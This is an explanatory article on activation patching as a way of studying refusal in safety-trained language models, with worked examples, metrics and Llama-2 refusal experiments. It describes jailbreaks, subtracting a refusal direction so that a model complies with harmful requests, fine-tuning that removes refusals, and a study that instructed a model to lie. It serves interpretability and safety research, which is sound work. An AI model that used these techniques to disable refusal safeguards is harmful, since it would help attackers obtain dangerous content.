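# Replacing hidden states in a language model to test what drives its safety decisions

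## What is a hidden state, and why would anyone replace one?

Activation patching is a method for finding out which internal states of a neural network cause its behaviour. Researchers run a language model on one input and record some of its hidden states, which are the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. They then run the model on a different input and replace the corresponding hidden states with the recorded ones. If the answer changes, the replaced states mattered to it. Since 2023, researchers have used this method to study safety, mainly to learn why a chat model refuses one request and complies with another.

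Replacing hidden states is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such causal interventions as perhaps the most powerful approach in the field. It also says that researchers who start with purely correlational methods often eventually use an intervention to check whether their findings are meaningful.

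### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length is fixed for a given model and ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

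The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part discards the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

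h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the hidden state for token i after layer l, a(i, l) is what attention adds at that layer and m(i, l) is what the MLP adds. The running sum is the residual stream, and a hidden state is simply its value after a given layer. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, all layers communicate through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

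The hidden states for a prompt form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model fills 640 cells, each holding one hidden state. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and, through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones.

Because attention only passes information forward, a state near the end of a prompt can hold a lot of information about the earlier text. Meng and colleagues use the example "The Space Needle is in downtown". The vector for "downtown" starts out encoding only the word and its position. Yet the model predicts "Seattle" from the final state at "downtown", so information about the Space Needle must have reached that position through attention, the only route between positions. Likewise, the first word of a chatbot's reply depends on the state at the last position of the prompt, so anything in the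 request that makes the model more likely to refuse has to reach that position before the last layer finishes.

Overwriting a single cell in the grid affects later layers at the same token and, through attention, at the tokens that follow. Earlier tokens keep their states, as do all other tokens at the same layer. These unchanged states still hold information about the original input, and attention can bring it back in at later layers.

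### Safety training and refusal

Training a model only to continue text does not specifically teach it to treat dangerous requests differently from harmless ones. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe the goal as a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones.

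Developers use safety training to teach a model which requests to refuse, along with other behavior such as honesty. Researchers study refusal the most, largely for practical reasons. It is close to a yes-or-no choice, and the opening words of a reply usually show whether the model is refusing. It is also easy to pair a harmful request with a harmless one in almost the same words, so that little else differs between them.

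A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers can count how often a jailbreak works without examining the model's internals, but this doesn't reveal the cause. The model may have failed to detect that the disguised request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm without this affecting its reply. These faults probably need different repairs. As late as 2023, *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that nobody understood how models get from an inappropriate input to a refusal.

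### What a probe leaves open

A natural first step is to read the hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from those states without changing them. If a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the states at layer 10, then those states contain information that separates the two. This doesn't show that the model refuses because of that information.

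*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a very small example of a network whose hidden states hold information that doesn't affect its output. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its three hidden states hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights on these states are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second state affects the output. A probe on the first state will still read i + j perfectly for every input.

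Replacement exposes the difference at once. Give the network (1, 2, 3), for which the right answer is 6, and overwrite one state at a time with the value it takes for (4, 5, 6):

| State | Value for (1, 2, 3) | Value written in from (4, 5, 6) | Output after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + j | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| i + j + k | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| k | 3 | 6 | 6 |

A probe would score perfectly on all three states, and the network uses one.

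Trained networks pose the same problem as this contrived one. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied how BERT, an earlier language model from Google, judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each pair were the same except for one word, which was replaced with a more general or more specific one, such as "plants" with "flowers". Some pairs also contained "not", which reverses the direction of the inference. To solve the task by rule, a model has to work out how the two words relate, then flip the result if the sentences contain "not".

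Probes trained to read the relation between the words succeeded at 34 of the 36 places tested in the network. A comparison with control probes trained on random labels ruled out the possibility that the probes were simply too powerful. Because the relation could be read almost everywhere, the result was little evidence of where BERT used it.

A probe for harmfulness has the same problem, probably to a greater degree. A word like "bomb" affects many later hidden states, and a good classifier will detect those effects whether or not they contribute to the refusal.

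### Observing a value and setting it

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal inference, introduced notation for this distinction. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone forces X to take that value. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the first expression as passive observation and the second as imposing a value regardless of the variable's original state.

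Pearl calls forcing a variable to take a value "surgery". *Causality, mediation and time* (2012) explains that the intervention cuts the arrow pointing into the variable and leaves the rest of the system alone. Replacing a hidden state does almost exactly this. Normally the earlier layers determine a hidden state h. The experimenter cuts that link, writes in another state h', and lets every later layer compute as usual. In Pearl's notation the operation is do(h = h'). The run that supplies h' is the source run, and the run that receives it is the target run. In *SoK*, a survey of causal methods in language-model security, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) write replacements in the same form. They treat each layer as a variable in a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a function that produces each one from those before it.

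Language models are unusually good subjects for this kind of work. A doctor can't observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this problem doesn't arise with a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same sentence under any intervention. Researchers can also inspect and change every variable in the network, so no causes are left unmeasured.

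Choosing h' is still hard. The model would never compute most lists of numbers of the right length, so inserting one of them may reveal little about how the model normally works. The obvious remedy is to record h' from a run on a real input, although Grant and colleagues show that many common interventions still push a network into states unlike its natural ones.

### Where the method came from

The technique has two main sources, both from 2020. One is the work of Vig and colleagues, who borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics. In Pearl's example of this analysis, a drug for a disease causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Part of the drug's total effect runs through the aspirin, called the mediator, and the rest is direct. Vig's team treated the components of a language model as mediators and gender bias as the outcome.

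Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. This change in the ratio is the total effect of the word. To measure how much of it passed through a single component, the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that component to the value it had taken for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect. The direct effect is the change when the word is replaced but the component is held at its value for "nurse".

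The team intervened on the attention heads of OpenAI's smallest standard GPT-2 model, using a related set of sentences. Heads are the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Changing just ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them together. The effect was not concentrated in this way in an untrained copy of the network, so the pattern came from training.

The other origin is the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in their 2020 study of BERT. They had the more demanding aim of testing whether the network followed a particular algorithm, so they worked out in advance what each swap should do. If a certain state held the relation between the two words, then copying in that state from another sentence pair should flip the network's answer when the relations differed and otherwise leave it unchanged.

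They picked the most promising of the 36 locations and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pairing of the 2,678 examples. The predictions held without exception within several groups of examples. The largest group had 98 members, which is a small share of the data, but if the swaps had acted at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would have been below one in a hundred million. So BERT seems to have followed the rule on some of the examples, and the experiment couldn't determine what it did on the rest.

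A 2021 paper illustrates the logic with addition. A network that sums 1, 2 and 3 might begin by adding 1 and 2. If it does, then replacing that intermediate state with the one from (4, 5, 6) must produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis. A later theoretical paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), brings mediation analysis and activation patching under the same framework, so the two lines of work now look like one method described in different ways.

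Meng and colleagues then applied the idea to whole hidden states and called this causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run, they left the input unchanged. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("Space Needle" in the earlier example), which usually kept the model from answering correctly. In the last run, they added the same noise but restored the hidden state from the clean run at one token and one layer.

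Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half, even though the rest of the subject was still corrupted by noise. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLPs. Restoring only their contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

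Replacing states at the very end of the prompt, in the last layers, also had strong effects. The researchers rightly found this unsurprising. The model produces its answer from the final state, so copying that state also copies the answer, however the model arrived at it. Their discovery was the effect in the middle layers, well before the model had to produce a word.

In 2023, researchers began using the method to study safety. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instructed Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie when answering true-or-false questions. They used probes and patching to trace the lying to five layers, where they found 46 attention heads they could use to make the lying model answer honestly. The LessWrong experiments on refusal, also from 2023, used a smaller model from the same family.

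Researchers who replace hidden states to study safety mostly want to know whether a given state drives the model's decision, and where in the network it first does so. They test whether inserting the state makes the model refuse a request it would have answered, and whether removing it makes the refusal disappear. The location matters because the final layer's state already contains the answer, so replacing that state can simply copy the answer.

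## How is a replacement experiment carried out?

In a replacement experiment, the researcher runs the model three times. The first is the source run, in which the researcher records a hidden state. The second is an untouched run on the target prompt, which shows how the model behaves by default. In the third, the researcher repeats the target prompt but inserts the recorded state at a chosen layer and token position, then compares the output with those of the first two runs. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) call these the clean, corrupted and patched runs.

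*Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat* provides a simple example. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with endings such as "bomb" or "pie". They ran the model on the harmful instructions, saved the hidden states and substituted them for the hidden states in runs on the harmless ones. They then calculated a refusal score for each patched run by taking the logit of "Sorry" as the first word of the reply and subtracting the logit of "Sure". A higher score means the model favours refusing more strongly.

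Each run tests one layer at one token, so researchers who want to map the whole grid of layers and tokens repeat it for every pair.

### Choosing the prompts

A replacement can reveal only the states that encode a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the source prompt is "The Louvre is in", the experiment shows where the model handles the landmark. If the source is the same sentence in Italian, it shows where the model keeps track of the language. Neither experiment reveals the parts of the model that prepare it to name a place, because the model uses those parts equally for both prompts.

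"Bomb" and "pie" differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a replacement that turns a request for a pie recipe into a refusal may have carried over the harmfulness alone or the whole idea of a bomb. Keeping the rest of the sentence fixed at least rules out differences in grammar, length and tone. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts of this kind for exploring, and a much wider range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

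The prompts also have to line up token by token, since a state recorded at the object of one sentence should go into the object of the other. A phrase like "teddy bear" takes more tokens than "pie", so the researchers in the Llama experiments added filler tokens on the left until the objects ended at the same position. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, designed a task to meet this requirement. Their two prompts ask the same two-option question and have the same number of tokens, but one tells the model to answer and the other tells it to withhold the answer. They point out that natural harmful prompts don't come in such pairs. However, a model told to withhold an answer may not work in the same way as one that refuses because of its safety training.

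Meng's team avoided using a second prompt by adding random noise to the first. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping key words, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. The peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, so the choice of method alone could determine whether a fact looked sharply or barely localised.

Zhang and Nanda's follow-up on a smaller model suggests why. In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right answer, "Mary". When the researchers swapped the names, the heads worked the same way on the new sentence. When they added noise instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. The noise had disrupted how the heads normally work as well as hiding the information, so Zhang and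 Nanda recommend swapping wherever the prompts allow it.

### Where to overwrite, and for how long

Replacing a state at a single position is the most precise test, but it can fail because the model has the same information elsewhere. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions telling a model not to produce a certain word. The experiment copied the state at one position from a run without the instruction into a run with the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than one percentage point. Later layers could still read the instruction from the other positions.

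Researchers can replace several positions at once to block such routes. When Liu and colleagues wrote refusing states into an answering run at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, replacing the last position alone produced no explicit refusals, while replacing the last three produced refusals 84% of the time. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) varied the size of the patch. Using 160 pairs of adversarial and benign prompts, it measured how often patches covering one or three layers and one, three or six tokens triggered a refusal.

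Patching a window of several layers gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the effect can't be attributed to any one layer. Zhang and Nanda restored the output of three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers together, then restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. The peak effect of restoring them together was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. A window can therefore show a strong peak where no single layer has much effect. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers and widening the patch only if the effects are small.

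Many teams also start with whole hidden states and then move to smaller parts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) first patched each layer, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then used a fast approximation to pick promising attention heads, and ran exact replacements only on the MLPs and the top five heads.

The researcher also has to decide how long to keep overwriting. A model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then generates its reply one token at a time, with a further pass for each. The simplest choice is to intervene in the first pass only. This still affects later passes, because attention in later layers keeps using vectors computed from the replaced states. But the researcher doesn't overwrite the states for new reply tokens, so the original behaviour may return after a few words.

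The alternative is to overwrite at every step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, call this lockstep patching. They fine-tuned chat models on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing, then wrote states from the intact model into the damaged one. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Both models read the same prompt. At one chosen layer, the intact model's states replace the damaged model's at every position.
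2. The damaged model, now running on borrowed states up to that layer, picks the first token of the reply.
3. Both models receive that token. The intact model computes its state for the token, and the code copies this state into the damaged model at the chosen layer.
4. The damaged model picks the next token, and the last two steps repeat until the reply ends.

In lockstep replacement, the intact model always continues the damaged model's reply instead of writing its own, so both models work from the same text. Lockstep is a much heavier intervention than a single overwrite because it keeps supplying intact states throughout the reply. If it restores refusal, the damaged model's remaining layers can still turn intact states into a refusal, as long as they keep receiving them. This result doesn't show whether replacing one state at the start would have been enough.

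### Where the source state comes from

Most of the experiments so far copy a state from a run on another prompt. The model really computed that state, but copying it also brings everything specific to its prompt, including the topic, into the target run.

Averaging the states from many prompts removes much of that detail. In an average over a hundred harmful requests, what is specific to bombs or viruses mostly disappears, and what the requests share remains. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. Replacing the state at the start of the reply with an average state from harmful requests brought refusal back to 100%, though a control patch showed that any state from the end of a prompt would have done the same.

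Lee's team took the replacement hidden states from another checkpoint. Both runs use the same text and differ only in the model's weights, so there is no need to match prompts or align tokens. Unlike a swap between prompts, this swap tests what a round of training changed. The two checkpoints need hidden states of the same length, and one is usually a fine-tuned version of the other, because unrelated models may encode the same information in different ways.

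Replacing a model's hidden states with those of a closely related model can produce behavior unlike that of either model. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Inserting the fine-tuned model's states at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored only −0.04.

Finally, a researcher can build a state that no run produced. The oldest version is ablation, which overwrites a state with zeros or with its average over a large dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for the network. Zhao and colleagues also allow for states crafted to imitate an attack. An artificial state lets the researcher choose exactly what to vary, but it may be unlike any state the model has processed before.

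### Three ways to change a state

Replacing a whole hidden state is the bluntest edit. If h_s is the source state, h_t the target state and h' the state after the edit, then

h' = h_s

and nothing of the target state survives at that position.

A finer edit changes the state along one direction only. Let d be a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. The dot product d·h, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, measures how far h extends along d. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for replacement along d, here in the notation used above:

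h' = h_t + (d·h_s − d·h_t)d

The bracketed term is the difference between the source and target states along d. Adding that much of d to the target state gives it the source's value along d and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Steering adds a fixed amount of d and needs no source state at all:

h' = h_t + αd

The researcher chooses the strength α. To remove a direction d instead, the researcher subtracts the state's component along d, which gives h' = h_t − (d·h_t)d.

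Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. If h_s = (3, 1), h_t = (1, 2) and d = (1, 0), then d·h_s = 3 and d·h_t = 1, so the gap along d is 2.

| Edit | Calculation | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state replacement | h_s | (3, 1) |
| Replacement along d | (1, 2) + (3 − 1)(1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Steering with α = 2 | (1, 2) + 2(1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Removing d | (1, 2) − 1(1, 0) | (0, 2) |

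Whole-state replacement also changed the second number. If the first number represented harmfulness and the second represented the topic, whole-state replacement would have copied both, while replacement along d would have kept the original topic.

Steering adds a fixed amount α along d, whatever the target's value was before, so it gives the same result as replacement here only because α happens to equal the gap between the target and the source along d. Suppose the target state had been (3, 5), which already matches the source along d. Replacement would set the value along d to 3 and leave the state unchanged, but steering with α = 2 would move it to (5, 5), past the source.

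Researchers usually compute the direction from average hidden states. Arditi and colleagues subtract the average state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. If the harmless average were (1, 1.5) and the harmful average were (3, 1.5), the difference would be (2, 0). Scaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0), which is the d in the example.

These edits support different conclusions. A successful whole-state replacement shows that something in the state matters, but not what. Replacement along d is a more specific test, although Makelov and colleagues show that it can sometimes work through a part of the state the model doesn't normally use. Steering shows that a push in some direction changes the behaviour, but the researcher sets the size of the push, and a large enough one can take the model far outside its usual range. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*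 (2026) adds and removes refusal directions but explicitly doesn't treat this as establishing causal mediation. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish between transplanting a state from a real run and adding an average difference, which may not produce a state the model would reach by itself.

### Measuring recovery

A raw change in the refusal score is hard to compare across prompts and models, so researchers usually express it as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

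recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Suppose a harmless target prompt scores −4, meaning the model strongly favours "Sure", and a harmful source prompt scores +6. After a replacement, the harmless prompt scores +3.5. The replacement moved the score by 7.5 of the 10 points between the two prompts, so recovery is 7.5/10 = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the replacement didn't change the score, and 1 means the patched run has the same score as the source run.

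Recovery can fall below 0 or above 1. If the patched run had scored −5, recovery would be −0.1, and the inserted state would have made the model slightly less inclined to refuse. If it had scored +8, recovery would be 1.2. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process images read bar charts, leaves such values as they are because cutting them off at 0 and 1 would hide interference and overshoot.

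The formula is also reliable only when the gap it divides by is reasonably large. If the source scored −3.5 rather than +6, a shift of half a logit would count as full recovery even though the model still favoured "Sure" by a wide margin. Researchers therefore often drop pairs where the source run doesn't clearly refuse. Lee's team excluded one model because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before any intervention.

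When source and target are different checkpoints, a state from the last layer of the intact model may not fully reproduce that model's behaviour. The state still has to pass through the target checkpoint's final steps, which turn it into logits, and fine-tuning may have changed those steps. In *Represented but misread*, the base model's states fully restored the fine-tuned model at layers 14 to 20 but only partly at layers 24 to 32, and the researchers note that the two checkpoints differ in those final steps. Lee and colleagues account for this by measuring both ends of the scale. Their floor is the damaged model's refusal rate with no patch, and their ceiling is its refusal rate when it receives the intact model's state at the last layer.

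### Inserting a state and taking one away

The harmful-into-harmless experiment tests whether a state is sufficient for refusal. If the model starts to refuse, the state was enough to cause refusal in that context. To test whether a state is necessary, the researcher runs the harmful prompt and overwrites one of its states with the harmless one. If the refusal disappears, the original state was necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two tests denoising and noising, and they stress that neither result implies the other.

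Suppose a model refuses only when state A represents a dangerous object and state B represents a request for instructions. Inserting either state alone into a harmless run doesn't cause a refusal, because the other is still missing. Removing either one from a refusing run stops the refusal. An experimenter who only inserted states one at a time would therefore miss the role of both.

Now suppose that either state is enough by itself. Inserting either A or B causes refusal, but removing just one changes nothing because the other remains. An experimenter who only removed states, one at a time, would conclude that neither matters.

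Real networks contain both arrangements, and the second can appear unexpectedly. Researchers have found attention heads that normally contribute little but take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Removing an important component may therefore seem to have little effect.

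Papers often describe a state that passes the insertion test as "the mechanism" behind a behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that the test identifies only one way of controlling the output, and others might work equally well. It treats necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input without the state, which depends on what else is held fixed. Running the experiment in both directions gives stronger evidence that the state is the mechanism, but does not quite establish it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, asks for a broader pattern in which inserting the state restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and both effects hold on prompts that were not used to find the state.

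Papers use the same terms for different things. "Clean" may refer to the harmful prompt, because it produces the refusal under study, or to the harmless one. Nguyen and colleagues use "source" for the run that receives the new state rather than the run that supplies it. The safest way to compare papers is to check which state went into which run.

### Why late replacements almost always work

A hidden state after layer L contains the result of everything the model has computed at that position up to layer L, so replacing it replaces the results of all those layers at once. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this in terms of what a component "has seen". A state from layer 20 of the source run reflects the source run's computation in every earlier layer, even though the researcher changed only one cell of the grid.

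Suppose a model's decision to refuse is formed at layer 10, and the remaining layers only turn it into words. Replacing the state at the last position after layer 10 would produce a refusal, and so would replacing it after layer 15, 25 or 31, because each of those states already contains the decision. After the last layer, the replacement is guaranteed to succeed if both runs use the same model. High recovery at layer 25 is therefore not evidence that layer 25 contributes to safety. The informative part of the curve is where recovery first rises.

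*Refusal mechanisms* reports this pattern in its own map and calls the strong effect of late states at the last token "unsurprising". It says the same of early states at the object. Replacing the vector for "pie" with the vector for "bomb" before the model has done much processing amounts to editing the prompt. The cells worth studying are between these two corners, where the model has processed the request but has not yet produced its answer.

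Near-perfect recovery at every layer is a reason to suspect that the answer itself has leaked into the patch. A programming error caused this in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), which patched states from runs with correct answers into runs with incorrect ones. For one model, StableLM-2, the code misread the layer numbering and inserted nearly final states at every depth. Recovery was uniformly high across the network and even exceeded 1.

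Researchers can test what a single layer adds by replacing only that layer's attention or MLP output and leaving the running sum alone. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, replacing the whole state at layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 percentage points in cases where the model had obeyed the instruction. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 10 points. The late states contained the effect of the instruction, but no single layer's attention at that position had produced it.

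### Choosing what to measure

A first-word score takes little compute because it needs one pass per replacement and no text generation, but it depends on picking the right words. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for building and testing chatbots, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as its first token on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. For that model, "I" works as a sign of refusal, although it can also begin "I'd be happy to help".

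The word that shows whether a model is refusing may come several tokens into its response. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I", which made "sorry" the third token and the word that declined the request the seventh. One remedy is to measure several possible opening words together. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares eight refusing words with eight complying ones, combining the logits in each set by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which gives the most weight to the highest-scoring words. It also repeats the measurement with 16 control sets of unrelated words.

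The scale used to measure refusal matters as much as the words being compared. If "Sorry" and "Sure" were the only two options, a refusal score of −4 would correspond to a refusal probability of 1.8%, and a score of +6 to 99.8%. The table shows how the patched run from the earlier example would score on different measures.

| Patched refusal score | Recovery in logits | Recovery in probability | Is "Sorry" the top word? |
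|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | No |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | Yes |
| +3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | Yes |

The same change in a logit shifts a probability more when the probability is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. They consider logits the more natural unit for judging how much a layer's contribution matters, because each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream.

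Zhang and Nanda show that the choice of metric can change a finding. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and measured the effect in probability, the last token of a subject such as "Space Needle" seemed 4.33 times as important as its middle tokens. The same kind of replacement gave a ratio of 1.22 when they measured the effect as a difference in logits. A researcher who used only probability would have made a much stronger claim about where the model recalls facts.

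Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the answer. In the task with John and Mary, one attention head was already known to lower the score of the right name. After the researchers swapped the names, the right answer's probability was only 3%, so no replacement could reduce it by more than three points. The head's effect was therefore not detected in the probability, but it was visible in the difference in logits. A safety experiment on a harmless prompt would have the same problem. If the refusal probability starts at 1.8%, a state that suppresses refusal can lower it by at most 1.8 points.

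Logit differences can mislead too, because a replacement that only damages the model's output can score as a partial success. Suppose a replacement disrupts the harmless run so badly that "Sorry" and "Sure" become equally likely. The score rises from −4 to 0 and recovery comes out at 0.4, even though the replacement did not move the model towards refusal. Checking the two logits separately helps, because a real effect should raise "Sorry" and not just lower "Sure".

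Researchers can score a complete, fixed answer instead of a single word. They feed the model the answer and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to each token. The chart-reading study does this because many numbers take more than one token. For refusals, researchers could compare the scores of a full refusing sentence and a full complying one, to avoid relying on the word "I", which can begin either. This would still test only those two sentences, and a model may refuse in many other ways.

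To learn whether a model actually refuses, one has to let it write a reply and then judge that reply. Arditi and colleagues search replies for typical refusal phrases and separately use a safety classifier to check for harmful content. They call the first measure a "refusal score" too, though it isn't computed from logits. Lee and colleagues also look for refusal phrases, in the first 400 characters, and they require the text to be coherent, meaning that the original model doesn't assign it too low a probability. Without this check, a broken model that happened to produce "I cannot" among nonsense would count as safe.

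Methods of judging full replies don't always agree. Of the 91,090 replies to harmful requests that Lee's team had labelled by both the phrase search and Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier, the two methods conflicted on 9,653, or about one in nine. In 8,917 of these cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Some of these replies restated the request and said it was illegal, which doesn't help an attacker but isn't a standard refusal. The team therefore reports refusal and unsafe content separately and never infers one from the other.

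Liu and colleagues found that a first-word score and a full reply can also disagree. Suppressing the correct answer among the model's options was easier than getting the model to write a coherent refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures and, while exploring, relying on continuous ones such as the logit difference, because partial effects disappear when every run counts as either a success or a failure. A yes-or-no measure suits the later stage of confirming a specific claim. The work of generating replies is another reason to use continuous measures early on. Lee's team normally tested 100 prompts but cut this to 40 for most lockstep sweeps because every layer and every control needed its own set of generated replies.

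## Does replacing a state switch refusal on and off?

Replacing a hidden state can make a model refuse a request it would have answered, or answer one it would have refused, but the same replacement rarely works in both directions. In 2023, researchers found that inserting one state at a certain place in Llama-2 was enough to cause a refusal, but resetting the attention heads behind that effect did not stop the model from refusing. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in 2026, on a different task. Replacing one state made a model give an answer it had been withholding, but the reverse replacement did not make it refuse.

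### A refusal to explain pie

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso ran the 2023 experiments, which compared requests such as "bomb" and "pie". In *Refusal mechanisms*, they wrote states from harmful runs into harmless ones, one cell of the grid at a time, and mapped the change in refusal score. The effect was strong in two corners of the map, where this was expected, and also at layers 5 to 15 of position 17. The token at that position is an opening bracket, the first character of the marker that Llama-2's chat format places after the user's request. Attention can bring information about the request into the bracket's state, even though the bracket itself has nothing to do with bombs or pies.

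They then replaced only the bracket's state, at layer 9, and let the model write a full reply to the request about pie. The model refused, and wrote that its guidelines did not allow instructions for a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item" and that making one without proper training could lead to serious health issues.

If the replacement had carried over the whole idea of a bomb, the model should have refused to discuss bombs. Instead, it refused a request that it still treated as being about pie. Arditi and Obeso concluded that the model represents the task separately from whether the task is harmful. That's a reasonable reading, but this one result doesn't quite establish it. They overwrote only one position, and the earlier positions still held "pie", so the model could have taken the topic from there even if the inserted state also contained something about bombs.

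Most of the effect at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. Replacing only those six heads' outputs produced a partial refusal, in which the model offered to help with the pie but said it couldn't provide a recipe containing illegal ingredients. When the researchers doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused explicitly but still gave some general tips on pies. With the same doubling, it refused to explain how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being". Arditi and Obeso illustrate these effects with individual replies rather than a refusal rate, so it's hard to know how reliably the six heads produce refusal.

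Arditi and Obeso tested whether suppressing the six heads would make the model answer harmful requests. On harmful prompts, they set the heads to their outputs from a harmless run, and in a separate test they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. Although the heads were sufficient for refusal, they were therefore not necessary, and the researchers inferred that other pathways can also trigger it.

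Another of their experiments did suppress refusal. For each of the six heads, they took the average difference between its outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. These differences pointed in similar directions, so they averaged them into a single direction. Adding this direction at the bracket, in layers 5 to 10, made the model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it there made the model comply with a harmful one. A likely explanation is that other components also write along this direction. Resetting the six heads leaves those contributions in place, whereas subtracting the direction from the residual stream acts on the sum of all contributions.

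### From components to a single direction

Arditi and Obeso kept looking for a refusal circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce refusal. In a 2024 post with new collaborators, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they say they found its rough outlines but struggled to learn much from them. They suggest in hindsight that this was because fine-tuning seems to adjust a model's existing circuitry rather than build new circuits, and they regarded refusal as a product of fine-tuning.

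They therefore studied features instead of components. If many kinds of harmful requests all produce the same intermediate signal, and that signal triggers refusal, then erasing it should stop refusals regardless of which components computed it. Adding it should also make the model refuse harmless requests.

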